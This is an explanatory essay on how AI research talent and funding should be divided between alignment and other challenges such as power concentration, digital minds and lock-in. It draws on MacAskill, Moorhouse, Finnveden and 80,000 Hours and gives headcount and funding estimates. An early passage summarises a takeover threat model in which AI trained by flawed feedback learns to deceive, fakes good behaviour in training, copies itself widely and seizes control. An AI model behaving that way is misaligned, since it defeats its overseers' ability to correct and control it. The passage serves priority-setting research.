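# How much AI research effort should go to problems other than alignment?

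## What is being compared, and how are research priorities ranked?

Much of the research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Other dangers would remain even if developers solved that problem. A small group could use obedient AI to seize a country, new weapons could spread faster than defences against them, and people might create digital minds that can suffer and give them no protection. The question is what share of talent and money should go to these other problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue for a wider agenda, but they also hold that the risk of losing control to AI gets much less attention than it should.

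### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse require it to perform at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Forecasters distinguish timelines, or estimates of how many years remain until AGI, from takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI then moves far beyond human ability and how quickly the world changes as a result. Takeoff could be fast or slow whether AGI arrives soon or late.

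An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. The argument that one would transform technology in general rests on growth rates. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once the two are of similar size, the total grows at roughly AI's pace. They consider a century of technological progress in one decade, a pace at which the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They calculate that this would take about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end, or perhaps 10,000 times allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, which multiplies it by about ten million over the decade.

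AI takeover means misaligned AI systems permanently taking control from humanity. In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sketches how this might happen. Developers train AI by trial and error. When the people judging its answers are confused or misinformed, they reward wrong answers and unintentionally teach it to deceive. A powerful system with unintended aims may then have reason to kill humans or confine them so that they cannot interfere. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such a system could fake good behaviour during training and try to take control later, after copying itself widely.

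### Three kinds of work

Technical alignment research tries to prevent this by scientific means. Researchers study how training shapes a model's goals, how to detect deception, and how people can supervise systems with more knowledge than they have.

Governance can also aim to prevent takeover, through safety standards, compulsory testing, and agreements between companies or states not to deploy systems that nobody can control. A lawyer who drafts such a rule is working to prevent takeover just as much as an engineer who builds a lie detector for language models.

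Non-alignment challenges are problems that would remain even if AI were perfectly aligned. They include highly destructive weapons, extreme concentration of power, lock-in (a decision or distribution of power becoming very hard to reverse), the welfare and rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, competition that rewards recklessness, and damage to society's ability to reason. AGI preparedness means work done now on all such challenges and on alignment.

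Many projects bear on both alignment and other problems. An international agreement to slow AI development would give both alignment researchers and legislators more time. The rights of digital minds pass the test easily, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that granting such rights could make AI takeover either more or less likely. AI systems that hold property and political rights would start any bid for power from a stronger position, but systems free to pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive anyone. Concern for AI welfare could also rule out some methods of control. Work on AI character, the values and dispositions a developer gives a system, often in a written specification, is also mixed. Getting a model to follow the specification is an alignment problem, while deciding what the specification should say is largely a separate one.

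The right split of effort also depends heavily on what "alignment" means. If it means that an AI does what its builder intends, a dictator's robot army can be perfectly aligned. Some people set a stricter standard, that the AI acts in the interests of humanity as a whole, which makes much of the problem of concentrated power part of alignment. Two people who want exactly the same projects done can therefore disagree about how much effort should go to alignment.

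### The "all or nothing" view

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one reason people leave non-alignment challenges alone, which is a view common among those who expect superintelligence that outcomes are "effectively all-or-nothing". If we fail at alignment, humanity loses control for good and nothing else we did matters, and if we succeed, superintelligence will help us with all our remaining problems. On this view, effort spent today on space law or digital rights is wasted either way.

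The view combines two assumptions. The first is that aligned AI would solve the other problems in time, so we can leave them to future, more capable AI (deferral). The second is that futures without a takeover are all about equally good, or at least that nothing we do now affects which of them we get. Doubts about the second assumption go back at least to Barnes's *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, which lists reasons why a world that avoids extinction might turn out wonderful or terrible. One reason it gives for a terrible outcome is that AI could let one ruthless person's wishes replace the combined preferences of many people, which steer society at present and are more reliably benevolent than those of a random individual.

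Karnofsky considered a range of issues besides misalignment, including power imbalances, early uses of AI, new forms of life, and policies that might persist through rapid change. He wished more people were thinking about them but still put misalignment first, less because of the stakes than because of what people can know now. He doubted that anyone today could say which digital entities should have rights, or which AI applications should come first, and expect the answer to hold up in a radically different world. He thought it a much safer bet that preventing AI from defeating humanity is good. This is a serious objection, and it does not depend on the all-or-nothing view.

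The category took its present shape with *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well, Other Than by Working on Alignment* (2024), a series of lists by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI and that also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. Finnveden sorted the projects under four headings: governance during explosive technological growth; epistemics, or how people reach well-founded beliefs; the sentience and rights of digital minds; and "backup plans" together with cooperative AI. The projects include norms for how states and laboratories should act if an intelligence explosion looks possible, and legislation against manipulative persuasion.

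The backup plans fit least well with the other items on the lists. They concern worlds in which developers fail to align AI and cannot keep it out of positions of power. Finnveden suggests that even then it may be possible to nudge the systems towards somewhat better dispositions, for instance by finding out which features of an AI's personality are easy to influence. Such work has no point if alignment succeeds, so it fails the test for a non-alignment challenge, but it is not an attempt at alignment either. It is included because the lists cover work other than alignment, and the items on them have little else in common.

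MacAskill and Moorhouse gave a positive definition the following year. They argue against the all-or-nothing view, saying that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before then. They call the developments worth preparing for grand challenges, or "forks in the road of human progress". A development qualifies if people's decisions about it raise or lower the expected value of all life that originates on Earth by at least 0.1%. They measure this value on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction at the bottom to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperates to bring about the best outcome at the top.

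The definition of a grand challenge is broader than that of existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. First, a grand challenge need not be drastic. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a technology that might let a totalitarian regime take 1% of all resources permanently. If value in a near-ideal future were proportional to resources, a one-in-ten chance of losing that 1% would just reach the threshold. Second, their definition depends on how likely outcomes are, while Ord's depends on whether they are possible. Under a stable world tyranny, a successful revolution might remain possible but very unlikely, in which case humanity would keep its "potential" but lose most of the value it could expect. Third, their definition does not assume that the far future matters, so someone who cares only about the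 next few decades can apply the same threshold to those decades.

AI takeover is a grand challenge on this definition, and so is a problem a hundred times smaller. The threshold therefore determines which problems belong on the agenda, but not how to rank them. It also doesn't determine how to balance survival (avoiding extinction or takeover) against flourishing (how good the future is if we survive), which Forethought's *Better Futures* treats as separate factors in the value of the future.

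### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for ordering priorities is a framework that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, devised and that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours developed further. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* the aim is to estimate how much good one more person or dollar does. Since nobody can easily observe that directly, the estimate breaks into three parts:

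- Importance (or scale): the good done for each percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability (or solvability): the percentage points solved for each 1% increase in effort.
- Neglectedness: the percentage increase in effort that one more person or dollar represents.

Multiplying these factors cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per extra person or dollar. Neglectedness matters because one newcomer to a field of ten adds 10% to its effort, while a newcomer to a field of a thousand adds 0.1%. The underlying idea is diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find harder or less useful things to do.

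80,000 Hours thinks the returns to work on a problem are most likely logarithmic, and Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives this from our ignorance of how hard the problem is. Suppose a problem is solved only when total effort reaches some threshold, but we do not know the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. A natural way to represent this is to spread our belief evenly over orders of magnitude, between the smallest plausible threshold *a* and the largest *b*. The chance that the problem is solved by the time effort reaches *x* is then ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). If a research question might take anything from 100 to 10,000 person-years, there is a 50% chance that 1,000 will be enough, so the first 900 person-years beyond the minimum add as much probability as the next 9,000.

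For a problem of this sort, we can write the expected benefit of effort *x* as *w* ln(*x*), leaving out a constant that does not affect marginal value. The weight *w* combines importance (how much good solving the problem would do) and tractability (how much progress a given proportional increase in effort brings). The marginal value of effort, meaning the good done by the next person or dollar, is the derivative *w*/*x*, where the factor 1/*x* is neglectedness. Each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, *w* ln(2), or about 0.69*w*.

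Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment has a weight of 100 and 1,000 people working on it, and that another problem has a weight of 6 and 40 people working on it.

| | Alignment | Other problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, *w* | 100 | 6 |
| People, *x* | 1,000 | 40 |
| Value of the next person, *w*/*x* | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average value per person, *w* ln(*x*)/*x* | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The two bottom rows give opposite rankings. Alignment researchers have done more good on average, so a donor who rewards past success would fund them. But the donor's money pays for the next researcher, who would do 50% more good on the other problem. That problem still has only about a seventeenth of alignment's weight, and the result doesn't imply that alignment researchers should switch en masse. Once newcomers bring the smaller field to 60 people, the next person there will also add 0.10, the same as in alignment.

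### How far to trust the formula

Counting the people who work on a problem is easier than choosing its weight, which is a judgement. If we had given the other problem a weight of 3 instead of 6, the next person would have done more good in alignment. Finnveden attempted such a judgement in *Memo on some neglected topics*. He wrote it before his lists, for a meeting of organisers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He thought the non-alignment topics were comparable to alignment in importance, more neglected, and probably less tractable, though he called their tractability very unclear. One of these topics is the danger that human deliberation goes wrong even without misalignment. He found it easy to defend the claim that 10% of the future is at stake there, and he compared that stake with the fewer than ten full-time-equivalent (FTE) years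 of work done on the topic within effective altruism. One FTE year is one person working full time for a year.

Finnveden also relied on a rule of thumb that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. If doubling the effort on a baseline problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times more tractable would be completely solved by one doubling, which is rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, to get the same 10% done, and few solvable problems are that hard. A hundredfold range is still wide. The two fields in the example above differ in size by a factor of only 25, so a mistake about tractability could easily outweigh what we know about neglectedness. Finnveden concluded that early work is valuable largely because it would show how tractable these problems are, which seems right, at least while so few people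 have worked on them.

The logarithm can also fail. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with a large, predictable component. If the task requires 1,000 units of routine labour, the first few hundred achieve nothing by themselves. The formula also makes the first person in an empty field look almost infinitely valuable. In practice, a new field has limited absorptive capacity, which is the number of people and amount of money it can use well at a given time. If the field lacks supervisors or an agreed set of questions, its fortieth recruit may achieve less than its hundredth does later.

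A problem's ranking also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, as malaria ranks above global health. If a problem is split into two halves, each with a weight of 3 and 20 people, both have the same *w*/*x* as the whole. But if all 40 people are in one half, the other looks like the best opportunity in the world. "Non-alignment challenges" is a very broad category, so comparing its most promising part with alignment as a whole will probably favor that part. Comparing the best part of alignment with all non-alignment challenges has the same problem.

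Neglect counts in favour of working on a problem only when others have avoided it for bad reasons, and a problem can look more neglected than it is. Biomedical scientists who never mention ageing have probably done most of the work against it. Specialists in arms control or constitutional law may also be helping to solve problems of advanced AI that they have never heard of. 80,000 Hours counts only people who work on a problem deliberately, and lowers its estimate of solvability where others have already tried the promising approaches. This keeps the calculation consistent, but it shifts the difficulty to solvability, which is the hardest factor to estimate.

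Future effort is even harder to account for, and 80,000 Hours says it has no general method for problems that will attract much more work later than they do now. With advanced AI, the difference could be enormous, because AI systems may do most of the later work. A field of 40 people is hardly neglected if millions of capable AI researchers will work on its questions before anyone has to decide them. But if those AI researchers arrive a year too late, the decisions will have to rely on the work of the 40 people.

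## How much is at stake apart from an AI takeover?

The all-or-nothing view assumes that all futures without an AI takeover are about equally good. William MacAskill argues against this in *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series that includes two essays written with Fin Moorhouse. He thinks humanity will probably survive this century but achieve only a small fraction of what it could. If he is right, we stand to lose more from mediocre futures than from catastrophe.

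### Survival times flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill writes the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, *V* = *S* × *F*. Surviving (*S*) is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (*F*) is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach.

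His main example, which he says is close to his own views, has *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, which makes *V* 0.08. If we removed every threat to survival and changed nothing else, *V* would rise to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If we left the threats alone but made every surviving future as good as the best feasible one, *V* would rise to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 0.10 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing the whole risk to survival.

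The ratio of the two gains is *S*/(1 − *S*) times (1 − *F*)/*F*. It is greater than one whenever *S* is greater than *F*, and is very sensitive to both. The first four rows below use MacAskill's figures, and the last is an invented case of someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks the survivors would do fairly well.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
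|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The two gains in the first row add up to 0.74, but the shortfall from a perfect score is 0.92. We get the remaining 0.18 only by solving both problems. If *F* were already 1, removing the risk to survival would add 0.20 instead of 0.02, so solving either problem makes solving the other more valuable.

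*Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. A value of zero corresponds to the extinction of all life from Earth, and a value of one to a future at the 99.99th percentile of your own probability distribution over how good things could get. We "survive" if nothing happens by 2100 that makes a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero almost certain. The model assumes that nearly all expected value lies in the far future, that we cannot affect whether civilisation survives later centuries, and that *F* is positive.

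On these definitions, the factor of 36 does not compare non-alignment challenges with alignment. Failures to survive include a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals, but also an engineered plague that ends all intelligent life or a human coup that destroys nearly all value. A takeover by AI systems that build something of modest worth counts as survival with low flourishing. Alignment research can therefore improve both survival and flourishing, and some of the work on *F* concerns what values AI systems should have.

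Multiplying the factors also ignores a connection between them. The worlds where we prevent a catastrophe are disproportionately those where the risk was high, and these may also have worse futures if they survive. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1% and a 38% risk. On average *F* is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. But 95% of the catastrophes we could prevent are in the badly run world, so the futures we rescue have an expected *F* of only 1.9%, and work on survival is about a fifth as valuable as it seemed. He acknowledges that the correlation could run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can support far more intelligence than we now know how to get from it, takeover is more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also do more good with its computers. He thinks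 the effect in his example is stronger, though this is debatable.

### Why the larger loss may not be the better opportunity

The figure of 36 compares complete solutions, which nobody can offer. A project that removed a tenth of the risk to survival would raise *S* from 0.80 to 0.82 and *V* by 0.002. Work on flourishing would match that by raising *F* from 0.10 to 0.1025, which closes 1/360 of the gap. Someone still has to find a project that can do this, even though it may sound easy.

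MacAskill guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. Taken literally, this leaves flourishing ahead by its advantage in scale, which he puts at about a hundredfold. But he concludes only that the two are comparable, and says that if the case for flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. His caution seems right, because if flourishing is only 10 times more neglected but 100 times less tractable, and we use the row of the table where the ratio is 1.9, work on survival comes out about five times better.

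Progress on these problems will probably be hard. One company can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research, but decisions about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space require laws, often international ones, and people who would lose from those laws may resist them. Fear of death could also lead many people to support work on survival. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all by 0.1 percentage points. Hardly anyone cares as much about whether distant galaxies are used well. MacAskill therefore expects the topic to stay neglected, but this lack of concern will also make it hard to persuade people. However, he recalls that takeover risk looked hopelessly speculative to him in its early days, and that he was wrong.

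The factor of 36, like any such ranking, also depends on where we draw the boundaries between problems. Suppose a great future depends on ten separate things going right, such as the treatment of digital minds and the distribution of power, and that each multiplies the value of the future by 0.8 on average. Then *F* is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, which is close to MacAskill's figure. Completely solving one of the ten raises *V* by a quarter, as completely solving survival would. Survival is then one of eleven equally large problems, and the large ratio comes from treating the other ten as one.

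### Would people with aligned AI reach a good future anyway?

The claim that alignment is not enough for a good future is older than these essays. By 2023 people were pointing out that developers mostly align AI with the tasks users set it. Developers can fairly easily collect examples of good poems or working code, and customers will pay for both. Training data that would teach a system to bring about a just society is much harder to specify, and the commercial reward is smaller. Systems trained to do tasks well would help their users get whatever they already wanted. Developers could instead try to align AI with the values people would hold after long reflection, but they would first have to want that. Few people in medieval Europe would have commissioned a machine to change their minds about homosexuality, even if they would eventually have come to accept it.

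MacAskill and Moorhouse think this matters a great deal because they think only a narrow range of futures would be really good. A society could be rich, peaceful and pleasant by our standards and still miss most of the value available. It might create digital servants who never complain and even enjoy their work, and be wrong to do so. Or it might leave most of the universe without good lives because creating them wouldn't benefit anyone who already exists. Wronged groups have often driven moral progress by protesting and organising, but chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do that, and we could design digital minds that never would.

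A narrow target can still be easy to hit, however. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether future people would aim at the good in the same way. It is natural to hope so, because people with superintelligent advisers would make fewer factual mistakes, could reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, and might correct whatever errors we leave them. Some readers of early drafts thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it.

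The paper gives reasons to doubt both that people would reach the same conclusions and that they would act on them. Much of today's agreement is about things that are useful whatever one values, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks satisfied preferences matter will both fund hospitals. If they gained the power to redesign minds, they may want very different worlds, so their agreement now is weak evidence that they would agree then.

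They argue that this holds whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, most people may find them alien, and may decline to learn them or learn them without changing how they act. If there are none, it is hard to see why different people, each reflecting in the way they prefer, would reach exactly the same answers about which experiences are best or how to trade one good against another. Many people also don't want to defer to their reflective selves. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after ages of ethical study, they would no longer think the expense justifiable.

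Greater wealth might make people more altruistic, since they could give away what they can't use themselves. The present evidence is weak but discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Rich people can also have selfish desires that no amount of wealth would satisfy, such as owning more galaxies than their rivals.

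Trade is a better reason for optimism. If most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority all the other galaxies we can reach. Each group would get nearly everything it values. Trade fails when several groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses, and it can go badly wrong if people make threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does.

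These arguments changed MacAskill's own estimate. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10%. With *S* at 0.8, an *F* of 1% makes flourishing 396 times as large a problem as survival, while an *F* of 5% to 10% makes it 76 to 36 times as large. The ratio deserves little trust when further thought can change it this much. But flourishing is still the larger problem unless *F* is above 0.8, and the arguments for convergence and trade don't come close to establishing that.

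### Would early choices last?

Even if *F* is low, working on it now is pointless in the long run if nothing we do has a lasting effect. Many people think extinction is the one exception, because it is permanent, and that the effects of everything else will "wash out". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies first that this view does not support the usual priorities. AI systems that seized control would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who thinks preventing takeover improves the far future has already judged which of two civilisations is better. He also argues that human extinction is less final than it looks. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth, and about an even chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos. If their civilisations would be as good as ours,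 preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it appears.

This is a good reply to someone who thinks we can know nothing about which civilisations are better, but it is less effective against Karnofsky's more moderate position that preventing takeover is the safer bet. MacAskill sees no strong reason for someone to have a view on takeover but no view on whether the US or China should dominate the world. However, someone can have views on both and be far more confident in the first.

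His second reply is that history has been changeable for reasons that may soon disappear. Rulers die, they cannot fix the values of their successors, and new inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. AGI could remove each of these limits. A government could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted, much as if the US Supreme Court could still consult Madison and Hamilton. A dictator like Stalin who could upload his mind might fill the whole Politburo with copies of himself. Democracies could entrench their values too, by choosing the preferences of the digital beings they create. And if star systems prove easy to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely.

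Someone could also achieve permanent control in stages. A government that can secure itself for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and those to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Overall, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover.

His argument requires that an early choice lasts, that it could have gone differently, and that we can tell whether its effects will be good. It is strongest on the first point and weakest on the last. He suggests that the American founders might turn out to have shaped the far future if their constitution influences the institutions that govern superintelligence, but nobody in 1787 could have planned for that. The mechanisms he describes make it plausible that somebody's choices will last, but it is much less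 clear that a researcher today can tell which ones to promote.

Some work requires less foresight because it aims to keep choices open. MacAskill calls a society "viatopia" if it can steer itself towards near-best outcomes without yet knowing what they are. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he suggests that short periods of reflection could lead to longer ones, much as power can be used to gain more power. Keeping choices open also partly answers the objection that people with aligned AI will correct our mistakes. They may well do so, but only if nobody has already taken away their ability to.

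### Whose scale, and whose future?

A more basic problem with measuring *F* is that nobody knows what the best feasible futures contain, and people with different moral views will score the same future very differently. If you think a world of healthy, free and prosperous people is already near the top of the scale, *F* might be 0.5, and the factor of 36 falls to 4. MacAskill accepts that we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and asks only that we judge whether we are further from the ceiling on flourishing than on survival. That question is easier, but answering it still requires an opinion about how high the ceiling on flourishing is.

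A low score on this scale can also make a future sound worse than it is. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes the authors' warning that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score close to zero. Someone could reasonably prefer securing such a world to a small chance of something vastly better, but the expected value formula does not allow for that preference.

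Other people give the far future little weight. MacAskill concedes in his introductory essay that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. He adds that "long-term" need not mean trillions of years, and that people can care about good outcomes without thinking they are all of morality. A short horizon removes most of the case for worrying about distant galaxies, but much of the case for preventing a dictatorship remains, because a dictatorship would harm people alive today.

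Some people think that adding happy people to the world has no value in itself. On that view, extinction is bad mainly for those it kills. But if we survive, an enormous number of beings will exist whose lives could go well or badly, and on many versions of the view their welfare matters a great deal. People who give suffering more weight than happiness may also conclude that the quality of the future matters a great deal, since they think a larger future is worth having only if it is a decent one.

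### The debate of March 2025

Much of this disagreement came out during *Existential Choices Debate Week* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The event ran from 17 to 23 March 2025, a few months before the essays appeared. Users debated the statement that it is better, on the margin, to work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". They placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and many explained their position in a comment.

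"Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. If AI systems killed every human and built a lasting civilisation, that would not count as extinction, so most alignment research fell under increasing the value of futures where we survive. MacAskill warned during the week that someone could disagree with the statement because they thought preventing takeover was the most important task, and he expected few people who understood the wording to agree with it. Some voters followed the definition, while at least one openly ignored it and agreed fairly strongly, so the votes cannot simply be added up to show how voters ranked alignment against everything else.

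In the comments, people who favoured reducing extinction mostly said that it was more tractable. Several accepted that better futures mattered more in principle but doubted that anyone could predictably bring them about. Others argued that avoiding extinction is good on nearly every moral view, whereas people trying to improve the future might entrench their own mistaken values. On the other side, some thought that total extinction was very unlikely this century, and one participant put it at around 1%. Some feared that a surviving civilisation might treat digital minds as we now treat livestock, in which case making survival more likely could do harm.

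A forum user called jackva objected to the question itself, arguing that few projects predictably serve only survival or only a better future, and that publicly trading off extinction against other losses would alienate potential allies. Another contributor also thought that activities serving both aims had more leverage than those that only improve the future. The objection is fair for much of AI governance and for efforts to help people reason well. It is less convincing for the rights of digital minds or the allocation of space resources, where someone has to decide whether to fund work that may have little bearing on whether we survive.

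## How many people and how much money go to these problems?

Roughly a thousand people work on alignment, while most of the other problems have tens of people each. Both figures depend on who counts as working on a problem, and for the small fields a different definition can change the count severalfold.

### Counting the people in AI safety

In 2022, the field had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety research and 100 in non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy), according to a detailed headcount. A September 2025 update had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The update's compiler searched for organisations with Google and an AI research assistant, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each one worked on safety. The technical list has about 70 entries, from one-person projects to the UK's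 AI Security Institute with 50 people. It includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

By these figures, technical work doubled in three years and non-technical work grew fivefold, but some of the growth probably comes from better searching. The newer version also gives more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while the older one gives fewer than 50. Part of that gap arises because the newer version assumes that every organisation has had its current number of staff since its first year.

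Several readers thought the 2025 count was too low. One of them, who works on technical safety at a university, pointed out that it measures employment at AI safety organisations, so it leaves out academics who do the same research without using the label and company staff who spend only part of their time on safety. The same reader suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and American centres for "responsible AI". Another reader noticed that the revisions to past years had consistently been upward, and inferred that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. There are errors in the other direction too. The non-technical list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was specifically about governing transformative AI.

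The company figures look especially low. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Even that number, which Olson meant to sound alarming, would be a few hundred people, several times the 85 that the 2025 list has at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Press reports put OpenAI's safety staff alone at roughly 200, and xAI's at two or three. Much of the difference probably comes from differing definitions, since a "safety" job at a company can mean alignment research, content moderation or policy.

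Conference papers also suggest that the organisations on the list employ only a minority of the people doing this research. One team had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers, and their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The team could check the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150 (16%). Many of the others are about making models resist malicious users. The researchers may never have thought about AI takeover, but people working on takeover can still use the results.

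80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. This is a reasonable figure to use. It is higher than the 600 on the staff pages and within the range the corrections suggest.

Many of the 500 non-technical FTEs work to prevent AI takeover, by campaigning for a pause in AI development or helping governments test models for dangerous behaviour. The technical list also includes a two-person group that studies lock-in. So we can't use the 500 figure as a count of the people working on problems other than alignment, and have to count them problem by problem.

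### The other problems

The best figures are for work on AI-assisted seizures of power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on this problem, fewer of them full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round that 80,000 Hours knew of totalled $4 million, though more money was available privately. These numbers come from familiarity with a small field rather than from a list, so they could easily be off by a factor of two.

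There is no comparable headcount for the gradual loss of human influence, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to obedient AI systems until people no longer matter to those institutions. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* suggests four organisations where one might do relevant research. One is Coefficient Giving, which is mainly a grantmaker. The other three have 18 FTEs in the 2025 lists: eight at Forethought, five at Rethink Priorities and five at the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which led the paper that gave the problem its name. Most of these people also work on other things, so the three organisations devote well below 18 FTEs to this problem, though academics elsewhere would add to the total.

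There is even less evidence on staffing and funding for digital minds, space governance, and AI tools for better reasoning and decisions. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people "in the tens" for many AI risks other than loss of control, but doesn't say which ones. Applying it here is an assumption, though one consistent with what else we know.

At least some funding is set aside for work on digital minds. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers from the charitable funding platform Manifund, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy has a private fund for the topic, and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic makes AI welfare one of its three priorities within AI safety. Only two of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference data are about AI welfare, but that count is a poor guide to how much work exists on the topic, because philosophers and lawyers rarely submit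 to machine-learning conferences.

None of the large funders that Manifund profiles lists space governance among its priorities. The field has an established legal profession, but of the five areas it probably has the fewest people working with rapid AI progress in mind.

The number of people working on AI for reasoning depends heavily on who is counted. Few people would describe their job as helping society think clearly through an intelligence explosion, which fits the very small amount of work that Finnveden found on human deliberation. The 2025 list has 16 FTEs at the AI Objectives Institute, which builds tools for public deliberation. But many companies sell AI systems for research, forecasting or fact-checking, and it is hard to say which of their engineers to include, so the total could be 20 or several thousand.

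### Counting the money

The figures in Manifund's digest add up to about $565 million in philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving provided $409 million of this, or 72%. The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, but this overstates the funding for AI because it includes $1 billion that Coefficient is allocating to all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Some money also appears twice. For instance, Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, is also providing $29 million of this year's main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Funding may soon grow a great deal, since TNW, a technology news site, reports a projection of about $37 billion a year in new giving from people and institutions made rich by OpenAI and Anthropic.

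Dividing the total between alignment and everything else is harder. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants using the websites of the 89 organisations the fund recommended, putting 86% in AI and 7% in biological risks, but the AI category mixes alignment with other concerns. Searching grant databases by topic does not solve the problem either. Manifund (2026) warns that an AI assigned most of the topic labels in its database, Trace, and that some of the totals are guesses.

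In July 2026 Coefficient announced $160 million for Resolution, which had merged with a group studying the inner workings of neural networks. This was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). It was 40 times the size of the public round on power concentration. Counting private grants would reduce that ratio, but it would probably still be substantial.

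Companies do not publish what they spend on safety, but salaries allow a rough estimate. A new technical safety researcher at some companies can earn around $1 million a year, including equity. If the companies employ between 85 and a few hundred people at that rate, pay comes to between $85 million and a few hundred million dollars a year, plus computing costs. Some companies also support outside work. Nvidia, for example, has promised computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

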